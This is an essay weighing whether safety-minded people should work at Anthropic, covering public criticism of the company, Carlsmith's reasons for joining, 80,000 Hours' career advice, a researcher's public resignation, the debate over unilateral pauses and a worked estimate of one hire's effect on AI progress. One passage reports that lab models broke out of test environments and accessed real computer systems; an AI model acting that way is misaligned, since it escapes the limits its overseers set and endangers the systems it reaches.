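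The best-known criticism is *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a declaration that Steven Pinker and others signed in November. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it and published it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about recursively self-improving AI yet races to build it first. They accuse it of using safety branding to court investors, employees and the public while it weakens its safety pledges and lobbies for rules that serve its interests. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) adds that Anthropic is trying to consolidate power.

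About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They include Soares, Samin, several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded e/acc, a movement that wants to build AI as fast as possible. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger in a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

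Verdon's signature is a reason not to treat the statement as a case for a slower race, because he can dislike Anthropic's branding or power without minding its speed. The signatories also do not claim that the race would be slower without Anthropic. They write that its rivals are racing too, and they single out Anthropic because it alone presents itself as a safety company. The long list of names shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but not how much the company has accelerated AI.

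The charge about lobbying could matter more for the race, because a law is one of the few things that could slow every company at once. In 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, criticised a New York bill called RAISE, saying it could impose fines of millions of dollars for minor technical violations and so put smaller companies at risk. The bill's author replied that it applied only to companies spending over $100 million on computing power for the final training of their models, and that courts rarely give the maximum fine for small offences. The author's argument about smaller companies was stronger than Clark's. Clark had other objections, including that the bill defined a "safety incident" so broadly that companies would report trivial ones. Separately, some Anthropic employees say they favour laws requiring safety plans and oppose only detailed rules that will soon be out of date.

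In October 2026 someone leaked a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, replied that policymakers had asked what the company's published proposals would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to put into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, argued that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it is asking for, and that Anthropic asked for too little. He also thought the bill might be no better than none, because it would have overridden so many state laws. Cimino's reply makes the draft look less like a secret plan to weaken regulation, but it doesn't address Mowshowitz's objections to what the bill would have done.

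Other critics accept that Anthropic does some good but object to its plan. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from the company's actions that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment research, and then let AI systems rapidly improve themselves. It would use the resulting AI for a "pivotal act", a decisive step that permanently changes the world's situation, such as preventing anyone else from building dangerous AI. CA23 considers the plan deeply flawed, partly because Anthropic's lead may be less than a month, but thinks that commercial success gives the company useful influence over policy and that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

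How much these benefits matter depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic could plausibly solve the problem if it mainly requires competent people who care about safety, in which case a good hire helps. If the problem is much harder, the same hire may help Anthropic build systems that nobody knows how to control. Mowshowitz calls the company's very good models "not entirely a good thing".

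## The view that it depends on the job, not the company

Samin objects to capabilities jobs at Anthropic but has no strong view on alignment research there. That leaves room for a middle position, in which an employee's own work can make the world safer or more dangerous whether or not the company does good on balance. Someone who holds this view can advise a friend to take one job at Anthropic and turn down another without first deciding whether Anthropic should exist.

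### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Joe Carlsmith defends this position at length and with unusual candour in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He is a philosopher who spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying the risks of advanced AI. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character, and he later co-wrote Claude's constitution.

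He thinks that the technology Anthropic and its rivals are building has a "double-digit" percentage chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic could play an important part in this. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try.

Carlsmith still thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world as it is. Frontier companies are unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in the strongest models, share what they find and support regulation, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things. He expects the benefit to outweigh what the company adds to the race. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be. Without Anthropic, some of its staff would be doing safety work elsewhere, and a fair comparison has to count that work. He is also wary of counting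 on the company to do good things that would cripple its business.

But he doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether to work there. He knows people who work on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to do net harm, and he thinks they are right to be there.

Carlsmith starts from the assumption that an employee is, to a first approximation, a "multiplier/strengthener" of whatever direction the institution already has. Companies create most jobs because the work advances their goals, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. Particular work can outweigh this, but he says people have to look at each case and allow for their own biases.

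A made-up example shows how an employee's effect can be the opposite of the company's. Suppose a company does 1,000 units of harm, and any capable employee makes it 0.1% more successful, which adds one unit of harm. If an employee's own research also does three units of good, the employee does two units of good overall. Now suppose the company does 1,000 units of good instead. An engineer there adds one unit of good by making it more successful, but if the engineer's own work also does three units of harm by leaving less time for safety research, the total is two units of harm. Both results depend on the three units, which nobody can measure, and people in safety jobs have an obvious motive to believe that their own research does that much good.

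Carlsmith's own job might have had little effect on safety, because most of the danger may come from models that disobey their constitution. "Do not take over the world" is an easy rule to write, and the hard part is building a model that follows it. Carlsmith gives this objection some weight, but he replies that badly chosen instructions could cause a catastrophe even in an obedient model, that the wording may affect how well training works, and that the wording also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power. These are good reasons to think the work is useful, but they give little indication of how large its effect is.

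One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay fully justified not working at Anthropic, then concluded the opposite. This misses the point, since someone who expects disaster has all the more reason to work wherever they can do most to prevent it. The reader also suggested that Carlsmith could do more good by campaigning for an international treaty, which is harder to answer. Carlsmith supports a global limit on building superintelligence, but he thinks people should also work on making AI safe in case no limit comes. He adds that a lab can help bring about a limit by sharing evidence of danger. He chose not to explain in detail how he had compared the job with his other options.

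### How 80,000 Hours' advice has changed

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers that do good, has based general advice on the same idea. Its June 2023 career review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said that many roles at leading labs could reduce risk. 80,000 Hours considered faster progress in capabilities probably harmful overall, but thought many capabilities jobs, especially junior ones, would do no harm and might do some good. It advised against a fairly short list of jobs, such as making the training of very large models more efficient, and guessed that marketing, commercialisation and fundraising were somewhat likely to be harmful.

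Most of the current version, 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), comes from a rewrite in August 2024. By then OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and several senior safety staff had resigned from the company. The rewrite changed "many roles" to "some roles", and 80,000 Hours now says that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up AI.

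It favours jobs in technical safety research, information security, some governance research and advocacy, and writing company safety policies. It recommends avoiding work on more powerful models, as well as jobs in business, product, marketing, design, communications, fundraising, human resources, sales and operations. It makes an exception for people who trust a company's leaders and structure enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. So even on this advice, the company matters a great deal for most jobs.

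80,000 Hours had not substantially rewritten the text again by September 2026, but its decisions about its job board also indicate its views. *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) explains that the organisation stopped advertising experienced roles in global health, animal welfare and climate change in July because it thinks transformative AI could well arrive within five years. In November the board listed 39 openings at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. It lists the OpenAI jobs despite 80,000 Hours' published doubts about OpenAI's leadership, which is consistent with the organisation's view that a good job can exist at a bad company.

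The organisation is not entirely independent of the industry. It discloses that its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Holden Karnofsky co-founded.

### What each job adds to speed and to safety

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours thinks scaling up this stage probably does more than any other work at a lab to bring transformative AI closer. A pretraining researcher contributes to safety mainly by keeping the company at the frontier, so the case for the job is only as good as the case for Anthropic. Some people who worry about AI accept that case. Drake Thomas, for instance, did independent alignment research before joining Anthropic's pretraining team in October 2024. Others think capabilities work at Anthropic does some good, but they would recommend it only to people with an exceptional talent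 for it, because they think most safety-minded people could do more good elsewhere.

80,000 Hours considers work on the later stages of training less likely to speed up the race. That advice is out of date. A month after the rewrite, OpenAI released o1, a model whose reasoning ability came largely from reinforcement learning, and every leading lab has since invested heavily in the technique. It would be a mistake to take a reinforcement learning job today because the review made it sound fairly harmless.

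Product and sales staff don't make any model more capable themselves, but most of the revenue they bring in funds work that does, because the company spends much more on capabilities than on safety. But a job's department isn't always a good guide to its effect. 80,000 Hours guesses that an operations job can be helpful if it consists of coordinating a safety team with the rest of the company.

Infrastructure jobs are the hardest to classify. In April 2026 Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed jobs managing engineers who work on specialised chips and on inference (running trained models). Cheaper inference helps a safety researcher who needs to run a model a million times to look for rare bad behaviour. It also lets the company serve more customers and run more copies of Claude on capabilities research. Shared tools probably help each kind of work in proportion to how much it uses them,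 so at a frontier lab they probably add more to speed than to safety. An engineer who builds tools only for safety teams avoids most of this problem.

The middle position looks strongest for information security. Security engineers try to stop anyone from stealing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. A thief would get a frontier model without the years of work, and might remove its safeguards. 80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is. But finishing security work faster can also let a company go ahead sooner. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its published rules on which safeguards its models need as they become more capable, has made some models conditional on better protection against theft.

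Staff who keep customers from using Claude to make weapons protect the public, but their work also lets Anthropic sell models that it might otherwise have to hold back. A commenter on *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic*, a post about these jobs, advised people who mainly fear that AI will escape human control to prefer the company's alignment science team, unless they are unusually well suited to mitigation work.

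Alignment researchers try to make models do what people intend, which also makes the models more useful. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree sharply about which research does. The answer probably varies between projects. A published method for detecting deception helps every lab and adds little to any product, while a method that makes Claude follow customers' instructions more reliably makes it a much better product.

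Policy staff have the least control over the direction of their work. They can help governments write good rules, and 80,000 Hours credits people at AI companies with contributing to the 2023 American executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in 2025. It also warns that they are helping their employer shape the rules for itself and its competitors. A reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* observed that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's views on the danger, but that these views do not appear to guide the company's lobbying. Unlike a security engineer, who protects the weights whatever the leadership believes, a lobbyist mostly argues for what the leadership wants, so the lobbyist's effect is hard to separate from the company's.

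### Lending the company credibility

A safety researcher can do excellent work and still help the race through effects outside their job duties. When a respected researcher joins a lab, outsiders may conclude that the lab is careful. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that labs attract idealistic people to capabilities work by looking serious about safety. Lawmakers may also become more willing to let the company regulate itself. If so, better researchers do more harm as well as more valuable research, because they lend the lab more credibility.

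At OpenAI, the good faith of some researchers was poor evidence about the company's leaders. One academic wrote a report on trustworthy AI with OpenAI researchers who sincerely supported independent oversight and protection for whistleblowers. The academic came to trust OpenAI more as a result, and suspects that the report had the same effect on others. Meanwhile, without those researchers' knowledge, OpenAI's leaders were adding contract terms under which departing employees could lose their equity if they criticised the company.

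Carlsmith shares the worry and wrote his essay partly to address it. He says he feels better about Anthropic than about some of its competitors, so his decision to join carries some information. He also lists disagreements with the company. For example, he is more worried about losing control of AI than most people there seem to be, and thinks he might push harder for regulation. Publishing his reasons is about as much as one person can do, but far more people will hear that he joined than will read them, and few employees publish anything similar.

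A better reply is that credibility does harm only when a company doesn't deserve it. If Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, people who trust it more because of its safety staff have learned something true. But this makes the effect of a safety job depend on the company again, which the middle position was supposed to avoid. The problem is smallest for a little-known person doing security work and largest for a famous researcher whom the company can put in front of journalists and legislators.

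Jobs can also change after a person accepts them. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. It advises employees to notice when their work drifts, keep friends outside the company and stay financially able to quit. Carlsmith prepared in a similar way by agreeing with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there. He says he will treat it as a strong reason to leave if he can't write freely enough.

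A reader asked Carlsmith why someone who might help judge whether a model is safe to release should own shares that might fall if he said no. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real, but planned to accept the equity for now and keep the decision under review. He wanted to be able to give money away, and he also cared about his own security and his family. He also argued that if only safety staff had to give up their shares, researchers who care about both safety and pay would have a reason to choose capabilities jobs. That is a fair point about company policy, but a company could avoid the problem by paying safety staff the same amount in cash. Since Anthropic went public, employees who own shares can look up what they stand to lose if the company holds back a model.

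## Whether employees should leave and speak out instead

An employee who loses faith in a frontier lab can also quit and tell the public why. Jacob Coxon did so in September 2026, and people in AI safety argued for much of the autumn about whether others should too.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, did pretraining research, which 80,000 Hours thinks speeds up AI more than any other work. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese commentary on New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who left leading labs. At first the work felt to him much like other mathematical research, and he thought he could leave the philosophy and strategy to others. Then he saw what researchers expected the next models to be able to do, and realised he might be afraid of the model he was about to help train, or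 of the one after it.

Coxon announced his resignation on September 8 in seven posts on X. He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence that improves itself. He said executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press had told him privately they were afraid. He wrote that Anthropic's staff were racing because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. He didn't think a private company should take such a gamble, and he thought anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists.

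Coxon's posts urged other researchers to "call for different conditions" but did not tell them to quit. He was optimistic that American labs could agree to slow down, and thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models more capable. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that Coxon had not told the public what to do about the danger. The complaint is partly fair, since an ordinary reader of the posts would not know how to help bring about a ban.

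In an interview with Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also sensed "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which fits Shaya Zarkesh's complaint that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its rivals. He did not claim to have uncovered any misconduct, so his resignation is evidence of what an informed researcher expects. He had worked there for only four months, or six weeks according to some critics. He gave up money by leaving two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still held shares in OpenAI.

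### What followed

The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) recorded 169 million views of the first post by September 13. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 had reached about 1 million.

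paddo thinks Coxon's posts spread so much further because people still working at the labs agreed with them. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes him as adding that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account broadly accurate.

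Timing and preparation probably helped too. Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and accessed real computer systems. Hours before Coxon posted, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had publicly wondered whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, The Wall Street Journal published an article quoting him, so he had evidently spoken to the press in advance.

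Anthropic responded to CBS with a statement about the strength of its safeguards. On September 12 Dario Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, and the next day he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo points out that they agreed about the danger but not the remedy, since Amodei's essay ruled out halting model training. paddo also wrote that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", but this was on the day of the CNN interview, when it was too early to judge. It is unclear whether Coxon influenced Anthropic's decisions to let in outside evaluators and delay its next frontier model, or whether Amodei would have published his essay anyway.

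Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals, including a special session and a select committee on AI. Some of the ideas predated the resignation, such as a bill to pause advanced AI that Bernie Sanders was already drafting. The Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four days of business left before the November elections. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually lose credibility.

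New York City's council moved faster, and its speaker asked Coxon to testify on October 5 at a hearing with representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines the city recovers because of their reports. Another would require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone deploys them in the city.

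It is harder to tell whether Coxon inspired further resignations. Several researchers had already quit OpenAI and Anthropic publicly in a single week in February (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The eight people in New York Magazine's article left in different years and for different reasons, including opposition to military work and a belief that research on unemployment would go better outside the companies. The publicity also did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares, as the company made a record stock market debut ten weeks after Coxon resigned.

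### Alexander's case against stopping alone

In October the blogger Scott Alexander published *Against SURA*, an essay against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", a position he thought was becoming too popular among people worried about AI. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alexander's definition of SURA in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Under this definition, employees who worry about alignment should quit, whether they work on capabilities or safety, and even if they think their company is better than its rivals. Companies and countries that share the worry should stop even if they expect others to carry on.

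Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks it probably won't happen, so the world also needs a fallback, Plan C. Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes how the fallback would work. Careful companies would race now and widen their lead as much as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it just before their less careful rivals catch up.

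Plan C needs companies whose staff and leaders worry about alignment. If the worried people have all resigned, the leading companies will have less reason to pause and fewer people who know how to use the time, though it is disputed whether even a worried company would give up its lead. Alexander objects that SURA damages the fallback to try to improve the odds of a pause that probably won't come. He thinks it even makes the pause less likely.

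Suppose there is a 10% chance of a global pause, and humanity's chance of surviving is 95% with a pause and 60% under Plan C without one. The overall chance of survival is then 63.5%. A wave of public resignations that raised the chance of a pause to 15% would still do more harm than good if it lowered Plan C's chance of success by just over two percentage points, because the world will probably have to rely on Plan C.

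If someone instead thinks Plan C has a 20% chance of working, the resignations would do net harm only if they lowered that chance to below 16%. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless in a race therefore have more reason to favour SURA. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how much a resignation changes either chance.

Mowshowitz thinks Alexander's strongest point is that a fallback is needed, and he agrees that the world as a whole should prepare for both outcomes. But he thinks the same action often helps both plans. For example, a public alarm might lead to a treaty, and might also make companies more careful if no treaty comes. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to help Plan C on balance, though he admits that even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

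In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) objects that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a leading lab stops its capabilities research and announces the pause. It moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them, and resumes training if nobody else pauses. The lab would risk only a temporary loss of position and keep the people Plan C needs.

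Alexander would presumably prefer companies to promise to pause if their rivals do. Irving replies that such a promise is not necessarily easier to get than a pause. To keep the promise, a company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. A company that pauses by itself can define a pause in terms that suit its own teams. This is a good answer to Alexander's argument about companies, but an individual can't resign on a trial basis in quite the same way.

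### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Plan C could be humanity's best chance of surviving and still be wrong for anyone to carry out. Mowshowitz starts from the idea that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop, and ideally tell others to stop too, unless they have a very good reason to continue. Deontologists judge acts by moral rules as well as by their results. Mowshowitz is not a deontologist, but he thinks such rules condemn the work.

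Some critics think the work is always wrong. Demanding a very good reason for it is a weaker position, and many people at Anthropic think the threat from less careful companies is reason enough. To answer them, a critic has to show that the threat is exaggerated or doesn't justify so great a risk.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, bases his objection on a principle he admired in Alexander's own essays from the 2010s: people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Alexander had distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for good people. Honest debate is asymmetric because it is easier to argue well for something true.

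Racing is a symmetric weapon because if each company follows the rule "get ahead, because we are the careful ones", all of them will race, including any that are wrong about being careful. Buterin also thinks that people who are sure they must win often face opponents with an equally good claim to be right. He concludes that Plan C is functionally the same as openly racing for dominance, although its supporters sound much wiser and more reluctant.

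The comparison works best for the years before the planned pause. A competitor can see how fast Anthropic is moving but can't verify what it intends to do with its lead, so the competitor faces much the same pressure under either plan. The plans differ later because Plan C includes a pause for safety work, which someone who only wants to dominate has no reason to make. That difference would disappear if the pause never happened.

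*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes the analogies Alexander used to answer Buterin. Alexander supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, though he thinks both main American parties are full of bad people. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainians to desert their army. He also makes the familiar comparison with nuclear disarmament. He argues that if good people can't get everyone to stop, they should not pressure the better side to surrender.

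Pace offers two different comparisons. In the first, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens is arming itself to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeated one of these groups, should reward the other. In the second, an employee's AI safety company switches to building a doomsday device because a rival is building one and the company considers its own people "slightly smarter about safety".

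These examples are closer to AI than Alexander's in one important way. Critics of the labs think building superintelligence is itself the dangerous act, whoever does it, whereas voting for a party doesn't risk killing everyone, and a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them. But Pace makes some assumptions that favour his argument. His government is strong enough to stop both groups, while Alexander is asking what to do if nobody can stop the less careful companies. The doomsday example also depends heavily on the word "slightly". If the new builders were ten times less likely to set off the device, the employee's choice would be much harder.

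The moral objection applies most clearly to capabilities work like Coxon's. A person could accept Mowshowitz's principle and still take a job in security or safety testing, as long as the job doesn't amount to helping build the dangerous system.

### Whether leaving slows anything

An employee who thinks the work is wrong should leave even if the lab fills the job the next day. If they think it is permissible, they still have to decide where they can do the most good, which depends heavily on what their leaving would change.

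In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks people who favour SURA need to believe some combination of four things: that making AI safe in a race is close to hopeless, that racing is evil in itself, that racing uses up valuable time, or that public resignations help to bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that SURA could be a good idea even if all four were false, because there may be other reasons for it. He also thinks resignations that raise the alarm obviously work.

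Coxon's resignation shows that employees who leave and speak out can attract attention and draw statements from powerful people. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public concern about AI rose sharply in the following week, and that the heads of several frontier companies increased it by calling for a slowdown. This weakens Alexander's claim that SURA hurts even the chances of a pause, at least for a single resignation. But Coxon favoured agreements between companies, which Alexander also supports, so we can infer little from Coxon's success about what would happen if whole companies stopped alone.

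The claim that resigning "obviously works" is also too strong if it means that resignations slow AI. Attention has to lead to laws, agreements or company decisions before anyone trains a model later or more carefully. Coxon's posts started a lot of discussion and probably helped get company representatives to a hearing, but the evidence that they delayed anything is much weaker.

Another problem is that Coxon reached an exceptionally large audience. Leike was much better known in the field when he left OpenAI, and Sharma left Coxon's company only seven months before Coxon did, yet each reached less than a twentieth as many people. A researcher who resigns publicly should probably expect an audience closer in size to theirs.

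### Leaving quietly, leaving publicly and objecting from inside

A quiet exit deprives the lab of the person's work but does little else. It satisfies a moral objection to taking part but gives the public no information. By Alexander's reasoning, it is especially bad when a worried safety researcher leaves quietly, because this removes someone needed for Plan C without helping the campaign for a pause.

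Some people leave quietly because they have signed agreements not to criticise their employer. In a statement on *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, Anthropic says its employees, unlike OpenAI's, never risked losing vested shares by criticising the company. It admits that its severance agreements used to include non-disparagement terms by default. It has been removing them and says it won't enforce the old ones against people who raise safety concerns.

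An employee who leaves publicly can tell outsiders something they didn't know, but loses a salary, access to the strongest models and any influence over colleagues. They also have to decide what to do next. One of the people in New York Magazine's article planned to stop taking part, resign and tell people roughly why, but had no idea what to do after that. But some former lab employees have set up AVERI, an organisation for independent audits of AI companies, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, runs the AI Futures Project.

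Hubinger criticised his company in public and kept his job. paddo argues that Coxon's resignation was only one person's claim, and that it became a disclosure when the head of alignment science confirmed it and gave a number. If Hubinger had followed SURA and quit a year earlier, he could not have confirmed it as an employee. But he posted his estimate in reply to Coxon, so it seems to have taken a resignation to get this much candour from the people who stayed.

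Leaders can ignore employees who object from inside. According to 不懂经, employees complained that leaders listened carefully, promised to change and then did nothing. Leaders can also point to frank critics on the staff as proof of the company's openness while keeping the same plan. Objectors have more power if the company believes they might leave. It would help them to decide in advance what the company would have to do to make them leave, and to tell someone outside the company.

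The right choice may also depend on the employee's job. Coxon made models more capable, so when he left, Anthropic lost some capabilities work and the public gained a witness. If Hubinger left, the public might gain an even better witness, but Anthropic would keep building the models he is worried about without its head of alignment research.

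## How much one hire changes

Nobody has measured the counterfactual effect of any AI researcher joining or leaving a lab, but a rough calculation shows how large it could be and which facts it depends on. For a capabilities researcher, there are four:

- how much the person adds to the lab's research output
- how much of that a replacement would have added
- how far the lab's speed changes the date at which anyone first reaches a given capability
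- what the person would have done otherwise, which might also have sped up AI

### A worked example

The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a lab has 2,000 technical staff and is two years away from some dangerous capability. One more average employee increases its research labour by 0.05%. Progress speeds up by less than that, because research also needs chips and hiring someone doesn't add any. Economists describe this with an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input grows by 1% and the others stay the same. If the elasticity of progress to research labour is 0.4, the lab moves 0.02% faster, which saves about 0.005 months, or three and a half hours, over the two years.

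A researcher worth fifty average ones increases research labour by 2.5% and progress by 1%, which saves about a week.

Both figures assume that the job would otherwise have stayed empty. If a replacement would have done 80% as much, the exceptional researcher saves the lab only a day and a half. Another lab may also reach the capability first. If each day this lab saves brings the first arrival forward by half a day on average, the researcher brings it forward by about 18 hours. The same two corrections reduce the average hire's effect to 21 minutes.

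If the exceptional researcher would otherwise have joined a rival and brought the frontier forward by 10 hours there, joining the safety-focused lab brings it forward by a net 8 hours. If the rival was ahead and the researcher would have brought the frontier forward by 30 hours there, joining the safety-focused lab delays it by 12 hours. If the researcher would otherwise have done safety work at a university, joining the lab brings the frontier forward by the full 18 hours, and the world also loses that safety work.

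The table starts from the average hire's three and a half hours, with no replacement, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are guesses.

| Input | Starting value | Range | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's output compared with an average employee's | 1 | 0.5 to 50 | 1.8 hours to 7.3 days |
| Technical staff at the lab | 2,000 | 4,000 to 500 | 1.8 to 14 hours |
| Elasticity of progress to labour | 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.7 | 0.9 to 6.1 hours |
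| Months until the capability | 24 | 12 to 60 | 1.8 to 8.8 hours |
| Share a replacement would have added | 0% | 90% to 0% | 21 minutes to 3.5 hours |
| Days the frontier moves for each day the lab saves | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 3.5 hours |

Ability and replaceability matter most, unless the lab is so far behind that its speed doesn't affect the frontier. Abler people also tend to be harder to replace. A lab can easily replace an average engineer but may find nobody close to an exceptional one. If a replacement would do 90% of the average hire's work but only 20% of the exceptional one's, the exceptional hire saves 400 times as much time. The table omits the effect of what the person would do otherwise because it is subtracted from the result, but it can turn a speed-up into a delay.

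One hire can also matter more than their share of the lab's total staff would suggest. In 2024 Anthropic's pretraining team had just over 40 people, so one more average member would have added about 2.5% to the team, the same proportion as fifty people in a lab of 2,000. If the whole lab had been waiting for that team's results, an ordinary member could have mattered as much as the exceptional researcher in the example.

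### When many people follow the same advice

The few hours that one hire saves the lab add up when many people follow the same advice. If 200 average people join, the lab's technical staff grows by 10%. With the same elasticity, the lab saves nearly a month over two years, before any correction for replacements.

Replaceability also works differently for a group. If a lab has ten openings and twenty equally good applicants, all of whom worry about AI, each can truthfully say that someone just as good would take the job, so each one's decision to join changes nothing. But if all twenty decline, the lab has to hire weaker people or leave the jobs empty. An organisation that advises thousands of people should therefore estimate the effect of all of them taking its advice, because adding up their individual effects would give too low a number. The error is smaller when many good applicants don't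 share the worry, which is probably the case at a lab as famous as Anthropic.

The benefits of joining add up in the same way. If 200 careful employees make a company more likely to hold back a dangerous model, each one's share of the credit is also tiny. So having only a small effect on speed is not a good reason to take the job, because that effect has to be compared with an equally small share of whatever good the company does.

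### Whether labs are short of people or chips

The elasticity of 0.4 is a guess, and the true figure depends on whether labs are short of people or of chips. Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of training, told Wiblin in May 2024 that people and time were "probably the main bottlenecks" at the company, which had plenty of computing power and data.

This supports a fairly high elasticity, but Joseph's comments about time suggest a lower one. He explained that trying an idea can take from a day to months, and that researchers can do only some of the work in parallel. They often have to understand one result before they can design the next experiment, and extra staff don't help much with that.

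Joseph also described an emergency before the launch of Claude's Opus model, when his team had nobody free for a critical research project. Ethan Perez, one of Anthropic's safety leads, and most of the safety team under him spent two weeks on it. Anthropic was short of people then, and its safety staff filled the gap by doing capabilities work.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest estimating the elasticity from spending. If a lab spends its research budget well, an extra dollar for staff adds as much research as an extra dollar for chips. The elasticity of research to each input then equals that input's share of spending. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would put the elasticity for staff at about 0.33.

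Research drives only part of AI progress, because models also improve when companies train them with more computing power. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given capability to a third each year, while the computing power used in training grows four- to fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms therefore account for roughly 42% of progress. Multiplying that by a third, the staff's share of all training costs, gives an elasticity of about 0.14, and the average hire then saves an hour and a quarter instead of three and a half. This may be too low, because the staff's share of research costs alone is probably higher. Even so, 0.4 looks more like a high guess than a cautious one.

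In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigated whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. They estimated staff numbers, pay, chip prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, giving 27 yearly observations. They fitted two models to the data and got opposite answers.

One model uses the total computing power available for research. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers, the labs used much more of it per employee. This gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58, where anything above 1 means that people and chips can easily replace each other. In that case, a new researcher could make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments.

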